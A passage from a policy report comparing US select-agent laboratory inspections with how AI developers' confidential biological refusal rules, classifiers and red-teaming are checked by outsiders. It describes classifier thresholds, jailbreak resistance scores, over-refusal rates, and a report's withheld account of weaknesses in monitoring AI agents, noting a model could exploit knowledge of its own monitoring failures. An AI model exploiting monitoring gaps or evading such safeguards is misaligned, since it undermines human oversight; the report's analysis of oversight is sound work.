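- The bacteria that cause anthrax and plague had gone to a facility that was not registered.

Inspectors could have found most of these problems by comparing lists. The auditors recommended that inspectors check a sample of entry logs, which suggests that they did not yet do this routinely. Seven laboratories are too few to estimate how often APHIS missed something, and missing paperwork doesn't prove that anyone was in danger. But expired approvals at more than half of the laboratories sampled are unlikely to be due to chance.

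APHIS agreed with only three of the 12 recommendations, although it proposed suitable corrections for two of those it rejected. It also complained that some of the wording was too alarming. USDA OIG revised part of the wording but still found the agency's response inadequate on nine recommendations. CDC and APHIS were much more cooperative with the later audits.

### Would a separate agency do better?

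One remedy for the conflict of interest would be to move the inspectors from CDC and APHIS to an agency that owns no laboratories. GAO did not recommend this, but it described a precedent. Until the mid-1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. Congress decided that the two jobs conflicted and created the NRC to regulate it instead.

A single agency could also end the program's division between two departments. In 2017, CDC and APHIS had different goals, different measures of success and no joint plan for staffing. Great Britain combined its inspectors of human and animal pathogens in 2008, after a laboratory accidentally released foot-and-mouth disease virus. Officials and laboratories there said that oversight of animal pathogens became stronger and that one regulator was easier to deal with.

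In 2025 Senator Rand Paul reintroduced the Risky Research Review Act, which would create an independent board for biological research. The board would mainly decide whether federal agencies could fund risky experiments, rather than inspect laboratories.

The case against moving the inspectors is mainly practical. Program officials told GAO that inspectors can ask CDC and APHIS scientists about unfamiliar techniques, and that the agencies can provide extra money and support. CDC officials added that being in the agency's emergency preparedness office had helped them respond quickly to the live anthrax shipments of 2015. A new agency would have to replace all this and compete for the same scarce specialists. Independence also doesn't guarantee tough enforcement, since the British regulator can't fine or prosecute other government bodies.

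Separating the program from CDC and APHIS would also have done little about most of the known failures. The program was already independent of Texas A&M and the Army, yet it missed the unreported infection at Texas A&M and the Army's live anthrax. Better access to information and more expertise in inactivation would probably have helped more. The conflict of interest matters for the laboratories that CDC and APHIS own, but these are a small share of registered entities, since all federal bodies together make up only 13%.

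A smaller change might therefore achieve much of the benefit. When Swiss officials found that a regulator was in the same hierarchy as a laboratory it inspected, they permanently transferred that laboratory's inspections to another jurisdiction. The United States could assign inspections of CDC's and APHIS's own laboratories to outside inspectors and leave the rest of the program where it is.

### Do the inspections prevent harm?

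The audits give good reasons to think that inspections improve compliance. Inspectors find many problems, including some that laboratories have overlooked, and require corrections. Some of those problems would presumably have led to an infection or a theft if uncorrected. But no auditor has estimated how many, and the number can't be inferred from a count of findings, which includes incomplete forms as well as faulty safety equipment.

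Accident figures don't show whether inspections make laboratories safer either. From 2013 to 2015, the 275 laboratories that CDC oversaw reported 341 losses, releases and other incidents, and HHS OIG noted that only one led to an illness. Inspections are only one possible reason for that low number. Protective equipment, vaccines, careful staff and luck may have mattered as much, and laboratories may not have reported everything. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare accident rates under different levels of inspection, or at least before and after a change in how inspectors work.

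The program could do part of this with its own records. In 2015, CDC's internal review recommended looking for links between inspection findings and risk. Two years later the program had not done so, and officials told GAO that they lacked the tools but were building a new database that would help. They have had that database, eFSAP, since 2019. According to GAO, the program chose its present risk scores because it determined that they best identified the most dangerous laboratories. It could test this by checking whether laboratories with high scores later had more accidents.

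## What can outsiders learn from the program's published figures?

Outsiders can read national totals, mainly in an annual report published since 2016. They can't compare risk scores with later accidents, because the program keeps its records on individual laboratories confidential. The latest report covers 2024. In July 2026, CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports*, the official list of these publications, did not yet include a report on 2025, which isn't unusual because the last five came out between September and November.

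### The annual report on 2024

The Federal Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections in 2024. CDC did 119 of them, APHIS did 24, and the two agencies did 53 together. Most (141) were verification visits between renewals, and only two were mainly about a particular compliance problem. These figures don't show what share of the 230 registered entities were inspected, because some laboratories had more than one visit and the annual report does not give the number that had none.

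Sanctions were rare. The program did not suspend or revoke any registrations, and one laboratory began a corrective action plan. The program referred one other case, about inventory and records, to APHIS's enforcement office for possible fines. It also notified the FBI of 14 security matters, including a trespasser who did not reach a registered area and a suspected phishing email.

Nine of the 14 notices concerned losses, and nobody reported a theft. Eight of the losses resulted from record-keeping errors, such as staff using up or destroying an agent without updating the inventory. In the ninth, the laboratory recovered the material.

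Laboratories reported 273 releases, but only 83 of the reports came from registered entities. The other 190 came from unregistered laboratories, such as those in hospitals, which the program does not routinely inspect. A technician there may handle a patient's sample on an open bench, with several colleagues in the room, because nobody yet knows what the sample contains. The colleagues' presence probably explains why unregistered laboratories gave check-ups, antibiotics or other health services to 876 people after releases, and registered ones to only 69. None of the releases caused an illness.

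The total of 273 is therefore a poor measure of the inspections, because it mostly counts accidents that inspectors had no chance to prevent. The 83 reports from registered entities are also hard to interpret, because a laboratory that reports minor events may be more careful than one that reports nothing. The program agreed that 42 releases carried little or no risk of exposure, and its breakdown implies that all 42 happened at registered entities. If so, about half of the 83 reports concerned minor events.

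### Trends since 2015

Some of the annual figures are comparable from 2015 to 2024. Over that period, the number of registered entities fell from 291 to 230, and the number of transfers the program approved fell by half, from 463 to 231.

Releases reported to the Federal Select Agent Program rose from 193 in 2018 to 215 in 2023 and 273 in 2024. Registered entities accounted for 66 of the 2018 releases, according to a report to Congress that Judicial Watch published. One release in 2023 made a worker ill. Laboratories may be having more accidents or reporting more of them. They may also be encountering these agents more often, since reports of finding a select agent in a sample rose by 30% between 2023 and 2024.

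Enforcement figures are harder to compare. According to Healio's *Labs handling hazardous agents report no accidental transmissions in 2015* (2016), an article about the first annual report, 20 laboratories were referred to another agency for investigation in 2015. The report on 2024 lists no more than seven referrals for possible fines in any year since 2015. The 20 probably include notices to the FBI, so plotting the two figures as one series would show a fall that may not have happened.

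The first annual report also covered inspection findings and the length of inspections, according to CDC's *Federal Select Agent Program first annual report released*. The report on 2024 gives neither. For more recent findings, an outsider has to look at training slides for Responsible Officials, the Federal Select Agent Program's *Analysis of FSAP Inspection Report Departures*. They supply the figures in this table, except that the totals and averages come from adding up the findings at each level of severity:

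| Year | Inspections | Unannounced | Findings | Findings per inspection | Serious findings | Repeat findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 189 | 90 | 830 | 4.4 | 56 | 39 |
| 2020 | 149 | 16 | 513 | 3.4 | 34 | 15 |
| 2021 | 206 | 0 | 674 | 3.3 | 34 | 25 |
| 2022 | 198 | 4 | 658 | 3.3 | 12 | 18 |
| 2023 | 198 | 81 | 771 | 3.9 | 28 | 22 |

In 2023, 198 inspections produced 771 findings, an average of 3.9 per inspection and an increase on the year before. The slides give a lower average for 2023, 3.1, without explaining the difference, and present it as part of a slight decline since 2019. They also describe a significant fall in serious findings, from 6.7% of the total in 2019 to 3.6% in 2023, although the number of serious findings more than doubled between 2022 and 2023.

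Inspectors recorded the most findings per visit in 2019 and 2023, the two years in which many visits were unannounced. Surprise may have helped them find more. The pandemic may also explain the pattern, because in the years between, inspectors worked partly or wholly remotely and spent more of their time on plans and records. An earlier set of slides, the Federal Select Agent Program's *Analysis of FSAP Inspection Report Departures* (2023), warns that changes in findings "may reflect sampling and not real trends", meaning that the inspectors may have looked at different things while the laboratories stayed the same.

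A comparison over a longer period has a similar problem. CDC's inspectors recorded about 16 findings per inspection from 2013 to 2015, based on HHS OIG's totals, and the whole program has recorded about four per inspection since 2019. Laboratories may have improved, but a change in what counts as one finding seems likely to explain much of the fourfold drop. The program now also records "general concerns", which are not violations and need no response. It recorded 1,267 of these from 2019 to 2023.

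### How promptly laboratories get their reports

The Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final inspection reports in 2025, 88% of them within its target of 30 business days. The average was 19 business days. The program attributes 19 of the 20 late reports to the government shutdown, which limited its work from 1 October to 12 November. Those 19 reports took 38 to 57 business days, and the other was one day late.

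The clearest improvement in the published figures is in the timeliness of inspection reports. CDC missed the target for more than a quarter of its reports in 2016, but every report was on time in 2022, 2023 and 2024. A prompt report can still be wrong or incomplete, and inspectors who notice less can finish their reports sooner.

The same figures suggest that there were about 169 inspections in 2025, down from 196. Seven of the 164 reports covered inspections from 2024, and 12 inspections from December 2025 did not yet have a report. The shutdown probably explains some of the decline, and there may also have been fewer laboratories to visit after *Brucella* came off the list.

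The 30-day target doesn't apply to decisions on new registrations, which can take much longer. In 2024 the program approved an application it had received in 2019.

### Are most laboratories compliant?

The annual reports on 2023 and 2024 both conclude that most registered entities follow the rules, but neither bases that conclusion on a count of what inspectors found. The report on 2024 cites the "small number of compliance issues" that it lists, which are mainly the handful of sanctions and referrals. But the training slides show that inspectors recorded 771 findings in 2023 alone, 185 of them moderate or serious.

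The figures support the claim if "compliant" means having no problem bad enough for a sanction, at least among the problems that inspectors noticed, but the claim is doubtful if the word means following all the rules. HHS OIG reported that CDC had found potential violations at every laboratory in its review of 2013 to 2015. The slides don't give the number of recent inspections that found nothing wrong, which an outsider would need to check the claim in the stricter sense.

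A small number of sanctions could also result from poor detection. Suppose the program suspends every laboratory where it finds a certain kind of dangerous violation, and it suspends two in a year. The annual report would look the same whether only two laboratories had such a violation or 20 did and inspectors missed 18 of them.

The number of sanctions also depends on officials' choices, so the lack of written criteria that GAO criticised in 2016 matters. The severity guide should have helped since then, but outsiders still can't see how officials apply it to a particular case.

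The figures for the staff hotlines are ambiguous in the same way. The hotlines received one report in 2024, and no more than five in any year since 2015. Either the nearly 9,000 people approved to work with select agents have few concerns that their managers don't deal with, or they rarely report such concerns to the hotlines.

The program reports that work with select agents in regulated laboratories has caused no worker deaths and no reported illnesses among the general public since 2003. This is its best evidence, because deaths are much harder to overlook than a faulty alarm. But Dugway shipped live anthrax to other laboratories for about 12 years with no known illnesses, so a clean record doesn't rule out a serious failure that nobody has noticed.

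### Estimating what inspectors missed

If two teams inspect the same laboratory separately, their findings can be used to estimate how many faults remain undiscovered. Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake the same way, by marking some and counting how many of those turn up in a later catch.

Suppose the red team finds 20 faults and the blue team finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The blue team has found 10 of the red team's 20 faults, or half. If it is equally good at finding all the other faults, its 15 must be half of the total, so the laboratory has about 30. The general formula is:

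estimated total = (red team's faults × blue team's faults) ÷ shared faults = (20 × 15) ÷ 10 = 30

Together the teams found 25 different faults (20 + 15 − 10), so they both missed about five.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. If the teams had shared 12 faults, the estimated total would be 25, with two missed by both teams. If they had shared eight, it would be about 38, with 10 or 11 missed. The teams must also agree on what counts as the same fault. In the invented university, the red team might record the key in the drawer, while the blue team might record that technicians could open the freezer.

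The method assumes that the teams find faults independently, so the blue team is no more likely to find a fault the red team found than one it missed. A shared checklist breaks this assumption because it leads both teams to check the same things and overlook the same things.

Suppose the laboratory really has 50 faults. The checklist covers 30 of them but not the other 20, such as a procedure that the staff follow exactly but that does not kill the pathogen. One team finds 20 of the faults on the checklist and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. The formula still gives 30 faults and five missed, but the teams have actually missed 25. The formula leaves out the 20 faults outside the checklist because neither team had any chance of finding them.

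The estimate is also too low when the faults on the checklist vary in how hard they are to find. Both teams will notice a missing signature, and both may overlook a subtle problem with the airflow. The easy faults increase the overlap between their findings, which makes the teams look more thorough than they are.

The estimate can also be too high, because the overlap between the two teams' findings shrinks if the laboratory repairs faults between visits or if one team concentrates on security and the other on biosafety. The teams would therefore need to inspect the same things at about the same time, without seeing each other's notes. Giving one team no checklist, or recruiting it from outside the program, would also help.

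HHS OIG's comparison of laboratories' own inspections with CDC's can't replace this. The laboratories found no problem in any area where CDC had found none, so the formula would imply that CDC missed nothing. More likely, the internal inspectors were less thorough, and many may have been using CDC's checklists.

The program already sends CDC and APHIS inspectors to some laboratories together, including 53 times in 2024. On a few of these visits, two groups of inspectors could examine the same rooms and records separately before comparing their findings. This would take more staff time, but it would produce an estimate of how many faults inspectors miss, which the published figures lack.

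### Figures that would measure quality

Other figures could show how well inspectors work, though each would cover only part of the question:

| Figure | What it would show | Does the program publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat findings | Whether corrections last | For 2019–2023, in training slides |
| Agreement between inspectors | Whether the result depends on who inspects | Apparently not |
| Detection of planted faults | What share of known faults inspectors find | Apparently not |
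| Faults discovered after an inspection | What inspectors missed when it mattered | Apparently not |

Repeat findings made up about 3% of all findings in 2023, and most concerned training and biosafety. The low share is encouraging, but the slides do not define a repeat finding. A better measure would be the share of previously found faults that were still present when inspectors rechecked them. It would still leave out any fault that inspectors missed both times.

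To measure agreement, the program could give several inspectors the same photographs, logs and security plan and compare what they record. If half of them called a key left in a drawer a serious finding and the rest called it moderate or ignored it, the program would know it had a training problem. The exercise would be inexpensive and would address the inconsistency that auditors have found. But high agreement would not prove that the inspectors were right, because they could all overlook the same problem.

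Planted faults avoid that difficulty because the organisers know what the inspectors should find. A laboratory's managers could put a harmless vial in a freezer without listing it, or leave an out-of-date training record in a file, and see whether the inspectors noticed. They would need the program's permission, since knowingly giving inspectors a false record can be a crime. The result would apply only to faults like the planted ones, because inspectors who find every stray vial might still accept an inactivation method that doesn't work.

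The program could calculate the last figure in the table from records it already holds. Whenever an accident or a complaint exposed a fault, officials could work out whether it had existed at the previous inspection and, if so, whether the inspector had recorded it. Texas A&M's missing vials and Dugway's live anthrax would have been worth checking this way. National totals for any of these measures would not identify a laboratory or describe its locks, and the secrecy law allows such statistics.

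## What do AI developers keep confidential, and who checks it now?

AI developers publish a good deal about the biological tests they run on their models, but much less about the rules for which requests a model should refuse. Most of the public information is in system cards, the long documents that OpenAI and Anthropic release with new models. Two examples from September 2026 are OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* and Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

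### From a written rule to a blocked answer

A developer starts with a threat model, which describes who might misuse the AI and which difficulties it could help them overcome. OpenAI currently worries most about a novice trying to make a known pathogen. It thinks such a person would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting, so one harmful answer matters less than a long series of them. OpenAI wrote three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and kind of attacker, and uses them to test whether its safeguards hold at every stage of making a weapon.

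The developer then writes its safeguard criteria. A written rule can't block anything by itself, so the developer turns it into examples. Suppose a rule allows general explanations of how respiratory viruses spread but restricts help with a failed experiment on one. People or another AI model write many requests of both kinds and label each one according to the rule. A model trained on these examples learns to answer the first kind and refuse the second, including requests that were not in the examples. OpenAI trained Astra on invented examples, examples from real use, and combinations of the two.

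The labels matter as much as the rule. If the rule is vague, two people may label the same request differently, and the model will learn an inconsistent version of the rule.

OpenAI trains its classifiers separately from the main model, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. A classifier typically gives each message a score for how likely it is to break the rule, and the developer chooses the score at which the system blocks it. This table shows the effect of that choice on an invented set of a million messages, 100 of them dangerous:

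| Score needed to block | Dangerous requests blocked | Misses | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 98 | 2 | 20,000 |
| 60 | 92 | 8 | 4,000 |
| 90 | 75 | 25 | 300 |

Raising the score from 30 to 60 would let through 16,000 more legitimate requests and six more dangerous ones. The classifier and the written rule are the same in every row. Someone at the company has to decide how many legitimate requests to block in order to stop one more dangerous one, and that decision is as much a part of the safeguard criteria as the wording of the rule.

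OpenAI's system has two main stages. A fast classifier picks out messages on biological or chemical topics. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, then classifies the answer using a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it is high-risk. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also has classifiers that detect patterns in the answering model's internal activity as it generates text. If a pattern suggests harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer until a separate check determines whether to block it.

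The last step depends on who is asking. OpenAI can make Astra decline a wider set of requests in high-risk situations, and an account that keeps asking for dangerous help may lose access. An organisation that OpenAI has vetted can join its Trusted Access for Biology Research program and get some answers that other users can't, although monitoring continues and the most dangerous help stays blocked.

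Anthropic goes further and gives the two levels of access different names. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model. Fable is for general use, and Mythos has looser biological safeguards for people and organisations that pass the company's Life Sciences Verification Program. The same question can therefore get a refusal from Fable and a full answer from Mythos, and both responses can be correct under the criteria.

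Good criteria help only if the safeguard is running. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological classifiers had not run on traffic from its contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap began the same month Anthropic first released a model with these classifiers. Someone who had read only the criteria would not have known about it.

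### What the companies publish

The broadest rules are public. Both companies define levels of biological capability and promise stronger protections for models that reach them:

| Developer | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: the model can give novices meaningful help to create known severe threats | Critical: it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention |
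| Anthropic | CB-1: it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, weapons with catastrophic potential | CB-2: it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon of that kind |

OpenAI treats Astra as High, and Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as CB-1. Neither company thinks its model has reached the higher level, though Anthropic says it is somewhat uncertain. Google DeepMind's public Frontier Safety Framework similarly defines "critical capability levels" for its Gemini models.

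Outsiders can argue with these definitions because they are public. Anthropic recently reworded its higher level to cover only whether a model can substitute for scarce experts. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called this a reasonable main scenario but worried that it leaves out other ways a model could help make a new weapon. The detailed refusal rules are confidential, so nobody outside can criticise them in the same way.

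The companies also publish many test results. OpenAI gave Astra 322 questions, written by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, about problems in virology experiments. Astra answered about 56% correctly, while an expert at roughly the 80th percentile gets 31%. Anthropic asked specialists to plan biological and chemical attacks with help from a version of Mythos 5.1 that had its safeguards removed. The specialists rated the help on a scale that Anthropic published in full, from 0 (no more useful than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, and no expert gave the model a 4.

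Both of those tests measure what the model can do. OpenAI also publishes scores for whether it refuses when it should. This table gives its results for biological requests, without the help of any classifier, where 1 is a perfect score:

| Type of request | What the score measures | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Safe responses | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| Dual-use (both legitimate and dangerous uses) | Safe responses | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.970 |
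| Benign | Avoiding unnecessary refusals | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.978 |

Astra is safer than the model before it, but it refuses slightly more harmless requests. OpenAI reports a much larger improvement against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's training. Astra withstood 98% of those seeking severe biological help, compared with 10% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's improvement, because OpenAI built the prompts to defeat earlier models. It also leaves out the classifiers, which would have stopped some of the older model's answers.

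All such scores depend on OpenAI's own decisions about which requests count as severe, dual-use or benign. A score of 0.998 is good evidence that Astra follows OpenAI's rules, but it is no evidence about whether those rules are sensible, because a model that perfectly followed a careless rule would score 1.

### What they withhold

OpenAI gives a few examples of what its system restricts for ordinary users, such as troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus, improving a method for growing or modifying a toxin, and scaling up a restricted process. A virologist can't tell from these examples whether OpenAI would restrict her own experiment. The full taxonomy that the safety reasoner applies is confidential.

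Anthropic describes its criteria even more generally. Its biological safeguards focused narrowly on certain weapons-related tasks when it introduced them in 2025, according to a post by its Frontier Red Team. Its strongest models now have expanded safeguards that also restrict dual-use research. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company made the change because current models can do more complex scientific work. The expansion does not cover every model. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, the same protections as the older Opus 4.8. Outsiders can therefore see that the rules became stricter, and roughly for which models, but not exactly what the rules restrict.

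| Part of the safeguard | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Risk levels | Definitions, and the company's decision for each model | Some of the evidence behind the decision |
| Refusal rules | Broad categories and a few examples | The detailed rules and threat scenarios |
| Tests | Descriptions, many scores, some scoring scales | Most of the questions |
| Classifiers | The general design and some results | The score that triggers a block |
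| Access | Who may apply, in general terms | The exact exceptions that approved users get |

Published scores are hard to interpret without the questions. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis of earlier model documents, found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. It used "benchmarks" to mean sets of questions with definite answers that a computer can mark. Epoch AI thought these were the only results outsiders could interpret clearly, because example questions were usually available. Google's higher share does not mean it tested more thoroughly, since a benchmark may be less realistic than a trial in which people attempt a task.

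### The reasons they give

OpenAI describes the safeguards section of its system card as a summary of an internal Safeguards Report, which has details that might be useful to attackers. It withholds its three biological scenarios for the same reason, but has shown them to unnamed "select trusted third parties" for feedback.

The public version of Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which describes the company's first biological safeguards at that level, omits proprietary information, preliminary analyses that were still changing, and information that could help attackers. Anthropic said the text it redacted from the public version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 would either directly increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercial information without enough public benefit to justify it.

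A more unusual reason for confidentiality is to keep information out of the data on which future models train. A model that learned how its own monitoring failed might be able to use that knowledge. Partly for this reason, the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covers all its models, omits certain weaknesses in how the company monitors its AI agents, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog. The blogger thought the omission reasonable but still a notable loss of transparency.

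Publishing test questions can also make them less useful, because the answers may end up in a model's training data, and a high score will then no longer show that the model can work the problems out. OpenAI keeps 60 of its questions about practical laboratory knowledge private and says this has kept them uncontaminated. It also thinks the test may have become too easy for current models and is considering retiring it. Developers could safely publish some questions from retired tests, as long as the questions themselves were harmless.

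Some of these reasons are stronger than others. A detailed attack scenario could clearly help an attacker, and so could the exact line between allowed and forbidden questions. Commercial sensitivity is a weaker reason for secrecy about a public danger, and the company itself decides whether the public benefit would be large enough to justify disclosure. An outsider can't tell whether a blacked-out passage would help a terrorist, help a competitor or embarrass the company.

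Two changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for severe risks, help a little. The updated policy requires Anthropic to disclose any redactions in its public risk reports. It also allows the company to divide the review of an unredacted report among several outside reviewers, according to an article on the investment site Webull. A biosecurity group can then read the biological part without seeing everything else, though there may be no single reviewer who sees how the parts fit together.

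### Government institutes

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in Britain are two government bodies that test AI models before and after release. They work with developers by agreement, and neither can demand entry to a company or order it to change a safeguard.

OpenAI described its work with CAISI and UK AISI in September 2025. CAISI looked for security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use a computer for its user. UK AISI tested safeguards and submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports, according to brainai-pro.pages.dev's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's post. Some reports led OpenAI to make engineering fixes or improve its policies or classifiers. Any change to a policy may mean that the testers affected the criteria as well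 as how well the system enforced them.

Anthropic gave the institutes unusually good access. In its own post that month, it said it had shown government testers its detailed content rules, including specific prohibited requests. The testers used the rules mainly to find places where the safeguards failed to enforce them. Neither institute has published a judgment on whether the rules themselves forbid too much or too little.

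The institutes also depend on developers for testing time. Before Astra's release, UK AISI tested whether people could monitor the model's reasoning. It could not finish testing Astra as an agent, and it warned that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. This work did not concern biology, but a biological test would face the same difficulty if the institute had to finish before a launch date the company had chosen.

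### Biosecurity testers and red teams

Developers also bring in private organisations. SecureBio tested Astra's biological safeguards with BioTIER, a set of requests that SecureBio had sorted into those a model should refuse and those it should answer. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered 95.3% of the benign requests, down from 99%.

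This is one of the few published tests in which someone other than the developer decided which requests a model should refuse. About 17% of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse got a substantive answer. Some of these answers may be failures under OpenAI's own criteria, and others may be answers that OpenAI deliberately allows because it disagrees with SecureBio about the danger. The published result does not separate the two, which would require comparing each request with OpenAI's confidential rules. SecureBio also noted in its earlier work on GPT-5.6 Sol that a model's answers can differ a lot in risk, so 17% is not the share of dangerous answers.

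The same test found a larger increase in unnecessary refusals than OpenAI did. Between the two models, the rate rose from 1% to nearly 5% on SecureBio's requests and from about 1% to 2% on OpenAI's. The two tests used different requests and methods. SecureBio also tested a version with safeguards, while OpenAI tested the model alone, so the classifiers may have caused some of the extra refusals.

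Four private red-teaming firms, which try to defeat safeguards to improve them, also tested Astra. Unlike ordinary users, they could see which stage of the system had blocked a request. OpenAI has hired such firms across several launches and says this helps them learn its policies and evaluation criteria. The four firms found no jailbreak in this round that met OpenAI's standard for a serious one.

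OpenAI asked the firms to look for behaviour that its policies are meant to block. If a policy mistakenly allows something dangerous, a tester who gets the model to produce it has not found a jailbreak. OpenAI's own red team can see the most, because it can read both the internal safeguard policies and the model's reasoning, but its members work for the company whose rules they are testing.

According to its *Voluntary Commitments*, Anthropic also runs a bug bounty through the company HackerOne, rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses in its classifiers. Anthropic does not choose these people individually, but they too are looking for failures to enforce the rules.

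Most of the outside work described in Anthropic's September system card concerns what the model can do. For instance, SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped develop the virology tasks, and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics helped test the model's skill at designing biological sequences. These tests help Anthropic decide how strong the safeguards need to be, but they don't show whether the safeguards block the right requests.

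### People who read the unredacted reports

METR, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has the longest public record of reading Anthropic's confidential risk reports. None of the reviews below concerns biology, but they show what a reviewer can get without legal powers.

METR saw all the redacted text in Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025), and Anthropic asked it to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. This check is valuable because a reader who has seen the redacted text can say whether the reason for hiding it is honest. Anthropic again gave METR an unredacted report, along with other materials, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

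The third review covered the risk that AI could speed up research too much. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's own internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to tell readers where private evidence had affected its conclusions. It published the original and updated reviews, with an appendix on the differences, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the update anticipated (METR (2026)). Readers can therefore follow part of the argument between the company and its reviewer, which they couldn't do if METR had published only a pass or a fail.

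In biology, the closest equivalent is SecureBio's review of the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. SecureBio knows the subject well but isn't a complete outsider, because it also wrote some of the tests Anthropic uses.

Anthropic has not disclosed a similar review for Mythos 5.1, according to *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. The post broadly agrees with Anthropic but argues for an independent check, because the company relied largely on subjective evidence and had become less confident in its own assessment. It suggests that an assessor with all the non-public data and answers to follow-up questions could at least publish conclusions about the risk. Most of this argument concerns the model's capabilities, and a reviewer could confirm that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 without reading its refusal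 rules.

Zvi noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, could have requested an outside review of the August risk report but had not. The trust can start a review without waiting for the company's managers, so this power, if used, might be more useful than another voluntary invitation.

Outsiders occasionally read AI developers' confidential drafts. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who oversaw a review of national biosecurity preparedness in the Obama administration, read Anthropic's report on suspected attempts at biological misuse before publication. She told The New York Times that the report supported concerns about people covertly using advanced AI. Her comments gave the public an expert opinion on the incidents, but she was not checking the rules that had blocked them.

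| Checker | Who chose it | What it could see | What it judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and UK AISI | The institutes and developers, by agreement | Test versions; for Anthropic, detailed content rules | Mainly whether safeguards worked |
| SecureBio, testing Astra | OpenAI | Versions of the model with and without safeguards | Behaviour, against SecureBio's own list of requests |
| Four red-teaming firms | OpenAI | Which stage blocked a request; some knowledge of the policies | Behaviour, against OpenAI's policies |
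| Bug bounty participants | Anthropic sets the terms | Not published in detail | Whether classifiers could be defeated |
| SecureBio, reading the February risk report | Anthropic | The unredacted chemical and biological section | The company's case about risk |
| METR | Anthropic | Unredacted reports or passages, and answers to questions | The company's case on sabotage and automated research |

In every row, the checker needed the developer's cooperation. Several checkers were still critical or found faults that the developer then fixed, so a checker chosen by the developer isn't necessarily lenient. But the developer can decide not to invite anyone next time, and a checker that wants to be invited back has a reason to be tactful.

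### New promises and state laws

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies, and several large developers joined a voluntary White House accord. An embedded evaluator could notice what a finished report leaves out. One with access to Anthropic's systems in 2025 might have asked why the biological classifiers were not running on contractors' conversations. How much an evaluator could learn and report about biological criteria would depend on whether she could read the rules, choose what to examine, and publish conclusions the company disliked, all of which the company controls under a voluntary promise.

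State laws are firmer, but those already passed mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also describe how they use third parties to assess those risks and the measures for reducing them. The law doesn't require an independent audit or give outside auditors a right to read the biological criteria.

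SB 53 also lets developers redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and explain each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted text for five years. California's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, including when a developer breaks its own framework. Developers therefore largely write the legal standard they must meet, and one with loose refusal rules could comply as long as its framework didn't promise stricter ones.

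New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, takes largely the same approach, requiring developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents. In Europe, developers that follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also give regulators confidential documentation.

Two other California bills, in their 2025 versions, dealt with the people who would do the checking. SB 813 would have let the state's Attorney General approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Each organisation would have proposed its own plan for judging developers, so the standard for biological safeguards could have varied between them. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct, and would have given people a way to report misconduct. It could have made auditors more honest, but it contained no standard for what a model should refuse.

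Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. The value of a compulsory audit of biological safeguards depends on whether the auditor can read the detailed criteria and on what the auditor compares them with. An auditor who checks a company against its own framework should be able to find a classifier that is switched off or a user who was approved without being vetted. Judging whether the company was right to let its model answer a particular question about a virus requires a standard from outside the company and someone who knows enough virology to apply it.

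## Where does the comparison with laboratory inspection hold, and where does it fail?

Legislators could apply much of the laboratory regime to AI by requiring a licence, giving officials a right of entry and letting them stop dangerous work. It is harder to say what standard inspectors should use to judge a developer's confidential criteria once they can read them.

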